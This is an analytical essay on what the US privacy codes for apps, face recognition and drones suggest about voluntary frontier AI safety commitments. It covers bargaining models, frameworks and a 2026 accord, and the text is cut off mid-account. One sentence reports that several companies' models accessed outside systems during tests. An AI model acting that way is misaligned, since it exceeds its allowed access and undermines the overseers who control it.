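# What the US privacy codes for apps, face recognition and drones predict about voluntary AI safety commitments

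## The privacy codes, the AI commitments and the question

Between 2012 and 2016 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, hosted three rounds of talks on consumer privacy, one each for mobile apps, commercial face recognition and drones. The participants were companies, trade groups, privacy advocates and academics. Each round produced a voluntary code, a written set of practices that a company may adopt or ignore. Talks like these, in which the government hosts and the participants write the rules, are usually called a multistakeholder process.

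Since 2023 AI companies have made similar promises. They have told governments that they will test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, and a dozen of them have published policies on what they will do if they find any. For the most part, no law required these promises when the companies made them. The privacy codes are an obvious basis for a forecast because they are old enough to have a record and also covered a fast-moving industry that knew its products far better than any regulator did. How far does that record predict what voluntary promises can make AI companies do?

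### The privacy blueprint of 2012

The Obama administration set out its plans for consumer privacy in *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World*, a report dated February 23, 2012, that officials came to call the privacy blueprint. Federal privacy law in the US covers particular sectors, and the administration wanted baseline protection in the commercial sectors it leaves out. The report's main proposal was a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The law firm Wiley's notice, *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*, lists its seven rights: individual control, transparency, respect for context, security, access and accuracy, focused collection, and accountability. "Respect for context" means that a company should use personal data in ways that fit the setting in which the consumer provided it.

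These principles are too general to settle what an app developer should put on a phone screen, so the blueprint paired them with codes of conduct, which stakeholders would write for one line of business at a time. According to JD Supra, a publisher of legal notices, the plan also called for more cooperation with other countries and a law authorizing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to enforce the bill of rights.

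The codes could have some force even without that law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly says it follows a code but doesn't has arguably deceived its customers. But the FTC can use this authority only against a company that has publicly made the promise, so adopting a code creates a legal risk that a company can avoid by not adopting one.

The proposed law would have closed that gap by applying the seven rights to companies that had not signed a code. The administration said that "even without legislation" it would convene the talks and produce codes that the FTC could enforce, according to the text printed by CNNMoney (2012).

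Congress never passed the law. In February 2014 a coalition of groups was still urging President Obama to advance the bill of rights, according to the advocacy group EPIC's *White House* page. The administration published a draft bill a year later, which Congress did not enact either. All three groups of negotiators therefore wrote their codes with only the FTC's deception authority available to enforce them.

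NTIA gave itself a small role in the talks. When stakeholders disagreed about what the bill of rights required, NTIA was to help them clarify their positions and look for compromises "rather than substituting its own judgment", a phrase that its *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* repeats from the blueprint. If the participants settled on something weak, NTIA had no mandate to strengthen it. The groups were not advisory committees, and no federal agency was asking them for policy recommendations.

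The process was very open. NTIA's *First Privacy Multistakeholder Meeting* (2012) invited all interested stakeholders, promised a webcast and admitted the press. NTIA had asked the public for topics beforehand, and most of the more than eighty commenters addressed the transparency of mobile apps. NTIA chose that subject partly because it offered "a strong opportunity for stakeholders to reach consensus" in a reasonable time.

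| Subject | Talks | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile apps | July 2012 to July 2013 | Code of conduct on short privacy notices |
| Commercial face recognition | February 2014 to June 2016 | Best practice recommendations |
| Drones | August 2015 to May 2016 | Voluntary best practices |

The blueprint had directed NTIA to seek "legally enforceable codes of conduct", and only the document on apps has the word "code" in its title. A company can publicly adopt a set of best practices and expose itself to the FTC just as it can with a code, so the change of name settles nothing in law. It does hint at how firmly the later participants wished to be held. (The drone talks also had a separate origin, in a presidential memorandum of February 2015.)

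### What the AI companies have promised

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Three sets of promises about them matter most here.

| Date | Commitment | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Joined September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. Joined July 2024: Apple |
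| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. Joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

The Biden administration presented the 2023 commitments as a first step. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it promised to develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation, much as the Obama administration had sought a privacy law in 2012. The Verge reported in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* that eight more companies made much the same commitments in September 2023.

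Companies promised more in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The company would set thresholds beyond which a risk counts as intolerable, and if it could not keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model.

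A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories. Of the other eight, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) have published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

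Companies and their critics had to agree on the wording of the privacy codes in an open meeting, whereas an AI company writes its own framework and can revise it alone. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

Frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A framework from 2024 is therefore better evidence about voluntary promises than a revision from 2026, which a company may have written to meet a legal deadline.

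Governments brokered several more arrangements in 2026, some much weightier than others. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, companies endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which concern understanding how people use AI and evaluating models in more languages and contexts, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Both may be worth doing, but neither would require a company to hold back a dangerous model. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) judged that the summit as a whole moved away from safety as its organising theme.

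In the US the talks turned to early access, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In June President Trump signed an order asking AI companies generally for such access. The signed order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026).

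By August officials had a framework for these reviews that leading companies had agreed to, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The NTIA talks were more open, since anyone could watch them and read the documents they produced. No outsider can check a company's conduct against a rulebook that stays private.

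The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the closest current counterpart to the privacy codes. It followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had accessed outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

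Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

In December the signatories added dates. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. (The December list has SpaceX in the place of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.)

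In 2012 the Obama administration asked Congress for a law alongside the codes, and in 2023 the Biden administration promised to pursue one. The signatories of 2026 accepted that codifying their measures may eventually make sense, but Trump opposes federal legislation. A company that signed in 2026 therefore had less reason to expect a federal statute than one that joined NTIA's talks in 2012.

### When a promise constrains

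Signatures are a poor measure of whether a code or commitment works. A company can support a code (speak in favour of it) without adopting it (publicly promising to follow it). It can also adopt a code without complying, or comply to the letter without changing what it does. The harder test, and the one that matters for safety, is whether a commitment *constrains* a company, meaning that it leads the company to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, such as spending money, delaying a launch or declining to collect valuable data.

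A lab can keep a promise that never constrained it, or break one that did. Suppose a lab already spends two months testing each new model and promises to continue. It keeps its word, but the promise has not constrained it. Suppose another lab would have tested for one month, promises four, and stops after three. It broke its promise, but still tested for two months longer than it would have otherwise. Counts of kept and broken commitments are therefore informative, but they do not measure constraint directly.

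Nobody can observe what the company would have done had it not signed, so the evidence is nearly always indirect. It is most persuasive when the company changed a practice after signing, similar companies that did not sign kept their old practices, and the company had reason to dislike the change.

For a voluntary promise to produce constraint, four links have to hold:

1. The parties agree on something costly, at least for some of them.
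2. They put it in words that a company could be shown to have breached.
3. Companies adopt it, including the ones whose conduct was the worry in the first place.
4. The adopters comply, and a breach has some consequence.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The 70% is made up, and in practice strengthening one link can weaken another. Companies will more readily adopt a code that requires little, and vague wording makes agreement easier to reach but a breach harder to prove. So a long list of signatories may be a sign of success, or a sign that the negotiators got it by requiring less.

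Under the 2012 blueprint, the government could compel companies only at the fourth link, through the FTC, and only if they had already adopted a code. NTIA held back and left the first two links to the parties. Without a statute, the third depended on goodwill, reputation and customer pressure.

The AI commitments have different strengths from the privacy codes. A promise not to deploy a model at all appears costly, and there are few enough frontier companies that most have signed something. The wording of the commitments looks weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of these documents and found commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether companies have kept them.

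Three cases are a small sample. Even if all three codes had failed outright and were independent trials, that result would be compatible at the usual 95% level with an underlying success rate as high as 63%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. They were not independent, because the same agency convened all three under the same president, with the same hands-off method and no general privacy statute in force. Nobody ran a fourth process with a firmer convener or a law soon to follow, so the record alone cannot show whether voluntary codes are weak in general or only when made this way.

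However, NTIA picked mobile apps first because agreement there looked reachable, so a poor result on apps should count for somewhat more than a poor result on a randomly chosen subject. Still, three cases are too few to give a success rate for AI commitments. They are more useful as case histories. Researchers can use them to see which link failed and why, then look for the same cause among the AI companies.

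## Theory: when companies agree to restrict themselves

In *When the Default Is No Penalty*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2016) traced the trouble with NTIA's privacy talks to the single fact that companies lost nothing by refusing to agree. She had some involvement in the process herself, since she, Stepanovich and Syed had sent NTIA comments before the drone talks. If she is right, the three codes mostly show what companies do when they face no threat from the law, and they are a good guide to AI companies only to the extent that AI companies are in the same position.

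### Bargaining with nothing at stake

Companies know things the government doesn't about what data their products collect, how much that data earns, and how much it would cost to collect less. The main reason to let companies help write the rules is to put some of this knowledge into them, and then to get the companies to follow them. But sharing the knowledge can hurt a company's bargaining position. If a company admits that it could delete its face scans every night for almost nothing, it gives its critics a strong argument for requiring it to do so. A company will share this kind of information, and accept limits on its business, if it expects a worse outcome should the talks fail.

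A penalty default is a rule that applies when a contract is silent and that at least one party would dislike. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts usually fill a gap with whatever most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that a term one party dislikes can work better, because it gives that party a reason to raise the matter beforehand. Their classic example is Hadley v Baxendale, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken crankshaft late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits that it could not have foreseen. Under that rule, a miller who stands to lose a lot from delay has to say so when booking, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

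In regulation, the default is the law that applies if the talks fail. Suppose a statute required shops to get written consent before scanning a customer's face, unless they followed an approved code. A company that knew a cheaper way to protect its customers would then be eager to describe it.

The 2012 blueprint contained a default of this kind. Under the proposed statute, a company could either follow an FTC-approved code or be directly subject to the general duties in the bill of rights, as Rubinstein and Hirsch explained to NTIA that March in *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct* (2012). Without the statute, a company that left the talks faced only the patchy law that already applied to it. Kaminski argues that the lack of federal law and enforcement does most harm around new technologies. NTIA chose these technologies as its subjects, so it was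 asking companies for expertise where they had the least reason to share it.

She goes further and argues that if the default is harmless, a company has reason to avoid the talks themselves. A company that takes part spends staff time, explains its practices in front of the press, and may come away with a code that the FTC can enforce against it. A company that stays out avoids all of this. TechFreedom (2015), a think tank wary of technology regulation, showed something of this attitude in its comments on drones. It wrote that America never had a federal camera law or a "Federal Camera Commission", and added that nobody had convened a multistakeholder process for cameras either. TechFreedom is not a drone company, so this shows only that the view was in circulation.

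Before the first meeting, Rubinstein and Hirsch, also law professors, had made much the same forecast as Kaminski, who wrote after two rounds of talks had run into trouble and might have fitted her theory to the results. They observed that some companies already followed industry codes written with little or no consumer input. Advocates in open talks would try to tighten those codes, so these companies did best to stay away. Other companies followed no code, and adopting one would expose them to deception cases over it. In return, the administration offered more trust from consumers and more lenient treatment from the FTC in any enforcement action. Rubinstein and Hirsch thought that many companies would find the first reward speculative. The second would not help a company that had adopted no code, because it couldn't deceive anyone about following one.

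Rubinstein and Hirsch also proposed a penalty default that did not need Congress. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and a practice can be unfair even if the company has broken no promise. They urged the FTC to use that power to treat the whole bill of rights as enforceable immediately. Every company would then have been at some risk, and adopting a code would have reduced that risk instead of creating it.

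Both arguments draw on research into co-regulation, in which industry helps shape the rules while government keeps the authority to approve and enforce them. Rubinstein, in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, places it between direct government regulation and purely voluntary codes. NTIA's codes were close to purely voluntary, since no authority had to approve them. Rubinstein and Hirsch preferred the environmental covenant, in which an industry negotiates its pollution cuts with the government. A covenant either replaces an existing rule or heads off a threatened one, so the industry has something to lose if the talks fail. Even with the internet standards bodies that the administration cited as a precedent, companies face a penalty for ignoring the standards, because products that don't work with the rest of the network don't sell.

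Still, bargaining needs more than a threat to succeed. Rubinstein and Hirsch cite conditions that the legal scholar Philip Harter set out in 1982 for negotiations over regulation. There should be no more than about fifteen parties, and none should be able to dictate the result. Each should expect to gain, and none should have to give up a fundamental value. The issues should be ripe for decision, and there should be several to trade against one another. NTIA's talks were open to anyone, and Rubinstein and Hirsch thought the issues around mobile apps were still emerging in 2012. The talks might therefore have disappointed even if a privacy bill had been moving through Congress.

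### What a threat is worth

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models how the threat of legislation affects negotiations between a regulator and a polluting firm. The firm corresponds to the app developer, and a cut in emissions corresponds to a code. Both sides know that the legislature may step in if they fail to agree. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. A higher probability of legislation generally leads to a larger cut in emissions. If the probability is high enough, the firm may cut as much as would be best for society, but this is not guaranteed. Even a weak threat can produce an agreement that requires very little, so the existence of an agreement does not show that the threat was strong.

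A cruder version of the reasoning fits on one line. Suppose that a code would cost a company *c*, that a law would cost it *L*, and that without the code the chance of a law is *p*. Suppose also that adopting the code removes the threat, and that the company cares only about its expected costs. It will then accept the code only if

*c* ≤ *p* × *L*

Suppose a law would cost the company *L* = 100, in any units. The company will accept a code that costs it up to 2 if it puts the chance of a law at 0.02, and up to 40 if it puts the chance at 0.4. Negotiators can get twenty times as much in the second case, even though the technology, the harm and the company's character are the same. A code that costs the company 2 might require a clearer privacy notice, while one that costs it 40 might require it to give up a line of business.

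Real threats are usually worth less than this, because signing a code rarely removes them. If a code only lowers the chance of a law costing the company 100 from 0.4 to 0.3, it saves the company an expected 10, and the company will pay no more than that for it. A single app developer among thousands barely changes the chance of a law by signing, so it will pay almost nothing, however worried the industry as a whole may be. Segerson and Wu (2006) describe a model of this type as one in which the regulator itself negotiates with the firm or an industry representative, but NTIA only hosted the talks and could neither pass a law nor promise that none would come.

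Adopting a code also burdens a company beyond what the code requires, because it adds exposure to the FTC. Suppose a company counts that exposure as a burden of 3. If it counts the threat of law as 40, the exposure will hardly affect its decision. If it counts the threat as 2, it will refuse even a code that requires no changes, and the talks themselves can come to look like the penalty.

Companies can also lobby to lower *p*. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as the outcome of a lobbying contest between a green group and a polluters' group, and the agreement that emerges still improves welfare. In the example, suppose that spending 5 on lobbying would cut the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.1. The company's expected costs from the law would fall by 30, and it would then accept a code costing no more than 10. *L* can also be negative, in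 which case the company wants the law and has no reason to prevent it. Rubinstein notes that leading technology firms had voiced support for federal privacy legislation.

Companies might restrain themselves anyway, to keep their customers. Rubinstein cites two economists, Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard, who argued in 2001 that an online marketer's main asset is its reputation with consumers. They could point to companies that had dropped plans to combine personal data after bad publicity. Legal scholars such as Jerry Kang have less faith in the market, because most people have little idea what happens to their data. Customers can't punish conduct they don't know about, so reputation probably restrains companies most when customers can see what they do. It would do more to stop an AI company from releasing a rude chatbot than from skipping a test for dangerous capabilities.

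After signing a code, a company decides separately whether to comply. In the standard model, given by Heyes, a company obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the penalty times the chance of detection. This inequality has the same form as before, but its right-hand side no longer depends on Congress. A company can therefore rationally sign a code because a law looks likely, then neglect it three years later because nobody checks.

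Rubinstein's history of a code for online advertising networks fits this account. The networks wrote the code in 2000 under pressure from the FTC, and membership fell quickly once the FTC changed its priorities and Congress passed no law. Membership recovered after the FTC returned to the subject. The dot-com crash and the later boom in online advertising happened at about the same times, so we can't attribute all of the change in membership to the threat of regulation.

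### When rivals stay out

If a voluntary effort prevents a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that contributed nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily. If both firms join the voluntary effort, each cuts to 8, but if only one joins, it has to cut to 6 to meet the target. Their profits are as follows.

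| | Firm B joins | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A joins | A 96, B 96 | A 84, B 100 |
| Firm A stays out | A 100, B 84 | A 64, B 64 |

If firm B joins, firm A does better by staying out (100 against 96). If B stays out, A does better by joining (84 against 64), because doing all the abatement itself costs less than paying the tax. So in the stable outcomes, one firm joins and the other stays out. The industry meets its target, but abatement costs 16 in total, twice the 8 it costs under the tax. With a stricter target of 12, it is also stable for neither firm to join and both to pay the tax.

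This makes low adoption look like less of a failure, at least for pollution, where the regulator cares about total emissions. In privacy and AI safety, one company's care doesn't offset another's carelessness. A careful app doesn't protect the users of a careless one, and one reckless lab can cause an accident even if all the others take care.

The example also leaves out the business a firm can lose to its rival when it holds back, which is important in AI. Suppose that two labs are each considering a delay for extra safety tests. If both delay, each loses 10. If only one delays, customers and researchers leave and it loses 60, while the other lab gains 20. *L* is still 100, and the threat of law goes away only if both labs promise to delay.

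When *p* is 0.4, neither lab will promise alone, because it would pay 60 and still face the threat. If both promise, each pays 10. A lab that then backed out would gain 20 in business but revive a threat worth 40, for a net loss of 20, so both do better to stay in. When *p* is 0.02, a lab that backs out still gains 20 but revives a threat worth only 2, so the joint promise collapses too.

Racing is usually a reason to expect little from voluntary promises, and it is a strong one when a lab acts alone. But it also means that a joint promise can be feasible where a solo promise isn't, if the labs can see whether the others are keeping it and a breach has consequences. The labs may still fail to reach a joint promise. Even with the strong threat, it is stable for neither to promise, because neither wants to go first. A government can help by getting them all to sign on the same day, which may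 be the most useful thing the White House and the Seoul summit did. The weak point is that each company can later revise its own framework alone.

### From privacy to AI

The small number of frontier AI companies should make costly promises easier to get than they were at NTIA. The six that signed the 2026 accord are well within Harter's limit of about fifteen. In a group of six, a refusal is conspicuous and each signature noticeably affects the chance of a law. But the group may change. Before the drone talks, the think tank ITIF (2015) warned NTIA that many future participants in a new industry may not exist yet, or may be too small to take part. In AI, for example, xAI signed the 2026 accord but was not among the companies that joined the White House commitments of 2023 and 2024.

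An accident at one lab could also lead to a law that restricts them all, so each lab has a reason to want the others to be careful. Its reason to be careful itself is weaker. If an accident would hurt six labs equally, a lab that skimps on tests keeps all the money it saves but would bear only a sixth of the industry's loss.

Staff may matter more for AI safety commitments than they did for privacy codes. Rubinstein, drawing on work by Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, describes how a code can change a company from within: an employee has to persuade the executives to approve it, and can later hold them to it. Some people work at AI companies because they worry about the technology, and they can cite a published promise when they think the company is breaking it. If a company would lose some of its best researchers by breaking the promise, it faces a penalty even without a law. This works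 only while those researchers are hard to replace.

Existing liability law is also a kind of penalty default, because a company whose product injures people may have to pay damages even without a new statute. It had less force in privacy, where one person's loss from a leaked profile is often small and hard to prove. And because a company can't pay more than it owns, the prospect of damages does least to deter the largest disasters.

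Racing and the amount of money involved, however, may make companies less willing to restrain themselves. Money alone changes nothing in the model, since a company makes the same choice if the cost of restraint (*c*) and the cost of the threatened law (*L*) both grow a thousandfold. But a company has less reason to restrain itself if *c* grows faster than *L*, which looks likely here. A lab could lose its place at the frontier through a long delay, whereas California's law requires a developer to follow a framework that it writes itself. Larger revenues also pay for more lobbying and make any fixed fine easier to bear.

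In Seoul, companies voluntarily promised not to deploy a model whose risks exceed a set threshold, even though keeping that promise could be enormously expensive. This fits the theory because companies weigh the expected cost when they sign. Suppose that withholding a model would cost a company 1,000, and that the company sees a 1% chance of ever having to do it. The expected cost is then 10. The company also sets the threshold itself, which lowers the chance further. Years later, when the company has a model close to the threshold, the expected cost may be several hundred, and the company will reconsider the promise.

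On balance, AI companies will probably be easier to bring into negotiations than app developers were, but harder to hold to any commitment that would make them lose their competitive position. How much harder depends largely on *p*, which has changed a lot since 2023.

### The case for voluntary codes

A legislature may still have good reason not to go first. According to Brookings' *Rulemaking and its discontents*, the blueprint's drafters chose codes because they thought formal rulemaking too cumbersome for a subject that shifts with every change in technology and data use. TechFreedom went further, arguing that the flexibility and speed the White House wanted "can come only from self-regulation". AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* doubts that Congress or the agencies have the expertise and resources to govern modern technology companies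 well.

The claim about speed has mixed support, since NTIA's drone talks took about nine months but its face recognition talks took more than two years. The claim about expertise is sounder, but Kaminski objects that companies have little reason to share their knowledge without a threat.

Learning before law seems to be the best of the three arguments. A voluntary practice lets people find out which duties are workable before a legislature writes them into law. For example, companies had tried out frontier safety frameworks before California made them a legal duty. A legislature starting from nothing in 2023 would have had to guess what such a document should contain. A weak code can thus be worth having if a law follows. It can also do harm if legislators take it as a sign that the problem is being handled and never pass a law. Advocates in a negotiation have to weigh both possibilities,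 because their approval is much of what makes a code look like a solution.

### Six predictions

The predictions below are for promises that companies make with no strong threat of law behind them.

1. The texts stop near existing practice. Most of what a code requires will be something that the larger participants already do or could do cheaply. A code that made several of them drop a profitable practice would count against the theory.

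2. Companies refuse flat prohibitions. A duty to give notice, or to "consider" a risk, leaves a company some control over what the duty will cost, and a ban doesn't. If companies do accept a ban, they will attach conditions that they control or that they think remote, as with the Seoul thresholds.

3. Advocates leave when nothing costly is on offer. Their approval is worth something to the companies, and lending it to an empty text may lower the chance of a law. The walkout from the face recognition talks is the obvious case to check. AI companies write their frameworks without outside negotiators, so there the same discontent should appear as public criticism or as resignations by staff.

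4. Adoption is thin. The companies whose conduct caused the worry will be the least likely to sign. For frontier AI this needs amending, because the companies are few and conspicuous: signatures may be plentiful, with the shortfall in what the companies do afterwards.

5. Companies loosen promises when they begin to bind. A promise that was cheap on the day of signing becomes expensive when a product is ready and a rival is ahead. Revisions that weaken a commitment should cluster around such moments, and companies should often cite competitors as the reason.

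6. Results improve where a law stands behind the code. With a statute in force, or a likely one that the companies would dislike, texts should ask for more and companies should comply more. If codes with a law behind them turned out no better than codes without one, Kaminski's explanation would be in serious trouble, and an unwieldy process or an immature subject would be the likelier culprit.

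## Negotiation records: how the three codes were made and who left

NTIA put the agendas, drafts and participants' statements from all three rounds of talks on its website, so anyone can trace who proposed what and when. These records only partly support the prediction that advocates leave when companies offer no substantial concessions. The best-known privacy groups backed the app code, although it required little of companies. They left the face recognition talks together and were divided over the drone code.

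### Mobile apps

The app talks opened on July 12, 2012. Their broad aim was to get companies to be more open about how their apps handle personal data. Participants spent the first weeks on procedure. According to Verdi's *The Privacy Multistakeholder Process Turns to Substance* (2012), NTIA polled them in August and sorted the answers into "general support," "mixed views" and "general opposition." But the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA on the NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013) says that nobody ever made clear what would count as success.

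Some advocates wanted to know how the industry worked before anyone wrote rules for it. The participants held several briefings, including one with academics invited by the consumer groups. Jeff Chester, who ran the Center for Digital Democracy, thought these barely covered the subject. In *Head in the Digital Sand*, Chester (2013) complained that Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon had offered nothing about their own activities. He wrote that the advocates stopped asking because they had few resources and did not want to appear to be stalling. Chester was one of the harshest critics of the talks, and the companies might describe events differently. Still, his account fits Kaminski's argument about why companies withhold their expertise.

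The aim of the talks narrowed during the first autumn. The first draft in NTIA's list of meeting papers came from Venable, a law firm whose partner Stu Ingis represented the Direct Marketing Association. The Consumer Federation of America wrote its own draft in November, and Ingis and two other lawyers then produced a combined one. For the November 30 meeting, a smaller coalition submitted short screens that an app could show its users. By February 2013 the main draft came with similar sample screens, and the final code covered only these short notices. By then the talks did not address what apps should be allowed to collect, and they may never have done so.

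Chester blamed NTIA for picking a narrow subject that suited the industry. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Consumer Action and the World Privacy Forum, all advocacy groups, were three of the four groups behind the short screens. The fourth was the Application Developers Alliance, a trade group. Advocates therefore helped shrink the code. They may have thought that a short notice was the best tool, or only that it was the most they could get. The meeting papers don't show which, because they record proposals but not the reasons for them.

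World Privacy Forum's *WPF supports NTIA Short Form Notice Code of Conduct* (2013) lists the members of the early core drafting team. Besides WPF and its three partners, they were the Future of Privacy Forum (a think tank), the software company Intuit, the law firm DLA Piper and the privacy certification company TRUSTe. These eight parties were well under Harter's limit of about fifteen, but the full meeting was far larger, and many of the people in it had not written the text.

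The stakeholders negotiating the app transparency code met for the sixteenth and last time on July 25, 2013, when NTIA asked them to choose among four positions. Consumer Watchdog's *Effort To Craft Apps “Transparency Code” Shows Futility of Multi-Stakeholder Process* gives the count for each position and NTIA's definitions of all four.

| Position | Votes | What the voter promised |
|---|---|---|
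| Endorse | 2 | An intention to adopt the code after developing and testing a notice |
| Support | 20 | Nothing, not even to recommend the code to members |
| Further consideration | 17 | Nothing |
| Object | 1 | Nothing |

Only two of the forty votes came with an intention to adopt the code. That 5% is not an adoption rate, because many of the voters were trade associations and advocacy groups, for whom adopting a code on app notices would have meant little. The 55% who endorsed or supported the code is not a good measure of approval either. The Consumer Federation of America says that several people from one organization could each vote. It abstained in deference to the other nonprofits that had worked on the text, and the Center for Digital Democracy also abstained, according to the Benton Institute's *Some privacy advocates question mobile apps agreement*.

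John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, called the distinction between endorsing and supporting "absurd Orwellian doublespeak". He said a company could announce its support in a press release and then do nothing. NTIA had told the voters that support carried no promise, but a customer who reads the press release has probably not read NTIA's definitions.

The participants disagreed about what they had decided. NTIA recorded that they had agreed to stop drafting the code and begin reviewing, testing and implementing it. Its head, Lawrence Strickling, called this "a seminal milestone", and the Application Developers Alliance called it a win for consumers and developers. The phone company Verizon was just as pleased in *How the NTIA convened a multi-stakeholder group*, but described the consensus more narrowly, as an agreement to move to user testing.

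Other trade groups denied that the code was finished. In *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code Seen As Unfinished Product*, a news report reposted by Consumer Watchdog, Rachel Thomas of the Direct Marketing Association says that participants had agreed to freeze the text for testing and that her group was not ready to endorse it. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, wanted everyone to be willing to change the draft after the tests. In *Privacy Vote Sends Mixed Signals*, another report reposted by Consumer Watchdog, Ingis says, "It is not a consensus and not done." He accused the drafters of trying to declare a consensus they didn't have. The Consumer Federation of America, which disagreed with Ingis about nearly everything else, made the same accusation.

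The participants had agreed only to stop editing and run some tests, which is much less than a code of conduct. NTIA's wording was accurate but made the difference easy to miss.

The advocates who supported the text made limited claims for it. In the ACLU's *Mobile App Code of Conduct an Important Step Forward*, Christopher Calabrese called the code "modest but important" because it would let apps compete on privacy. He added that a year's work on "just this single measure" showed the need for a comprehensive privacy law. Simpson, who thought the code nearly worthless, drew the same conclusion. The Consumer Federation of America also worried that American trade negotiators would cite the talks to Europeans as proof that the US could protect privacy without passing laws.

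The prediction that advocates leave when companies offer no major concession fits this case poorly. The ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) all voted to support a code that would require companies to do little more than add a new screen. They could accept this small gain and keep asking Congress for a larger one, and supporting the code did not mean approving a practice they opposed.

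### Face recognition

NTIA announced its second subject in December 2013, with the goal of a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for commercial face recognition. The first meeting was on February 6, 2014. NTIA's record of the talks lists eight meetings by the end of July, many of them devoted to learning. The group heard from technical experts and the FTC, and held a conference call with the French data protection authority. Both sides also offered texts early. The ACLU submitted an ethical framework and the Interactive Advertising Bureau its own principles in May, and the International Biometrics Industry Association submitted best practices in June.

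By December 2014 the participants were working on details, such as how long a company may keep face data and how a person might have a face template withdrawn from a database. (A template is the set of measurements that software compares to recognize a face.) They had not settled the main question of consent, which was whether the default should be opt-in or opt-out, as the law firm Hunton explained. An opt-in rule requires a company to get permission before it uses face recognition on someone, while an opt-out rule lets it go ahead until the person objects. They were also undecided about an exception for preventing fraud and theft, according to Biometric Update's *NTIA stakeholders to discuss commercial facial recognition technology*.

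They didn't meet again until June 11, 2015. Alvaro Bedoya, who directed Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, described the breakdown in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. The consumer groups first proposed a general opt-in rule with exceptions. When the industry side could not agree to that, they offered a narrower rule, which it also could not agree to. Computerworld reported that the privacy groups left the meeting early.

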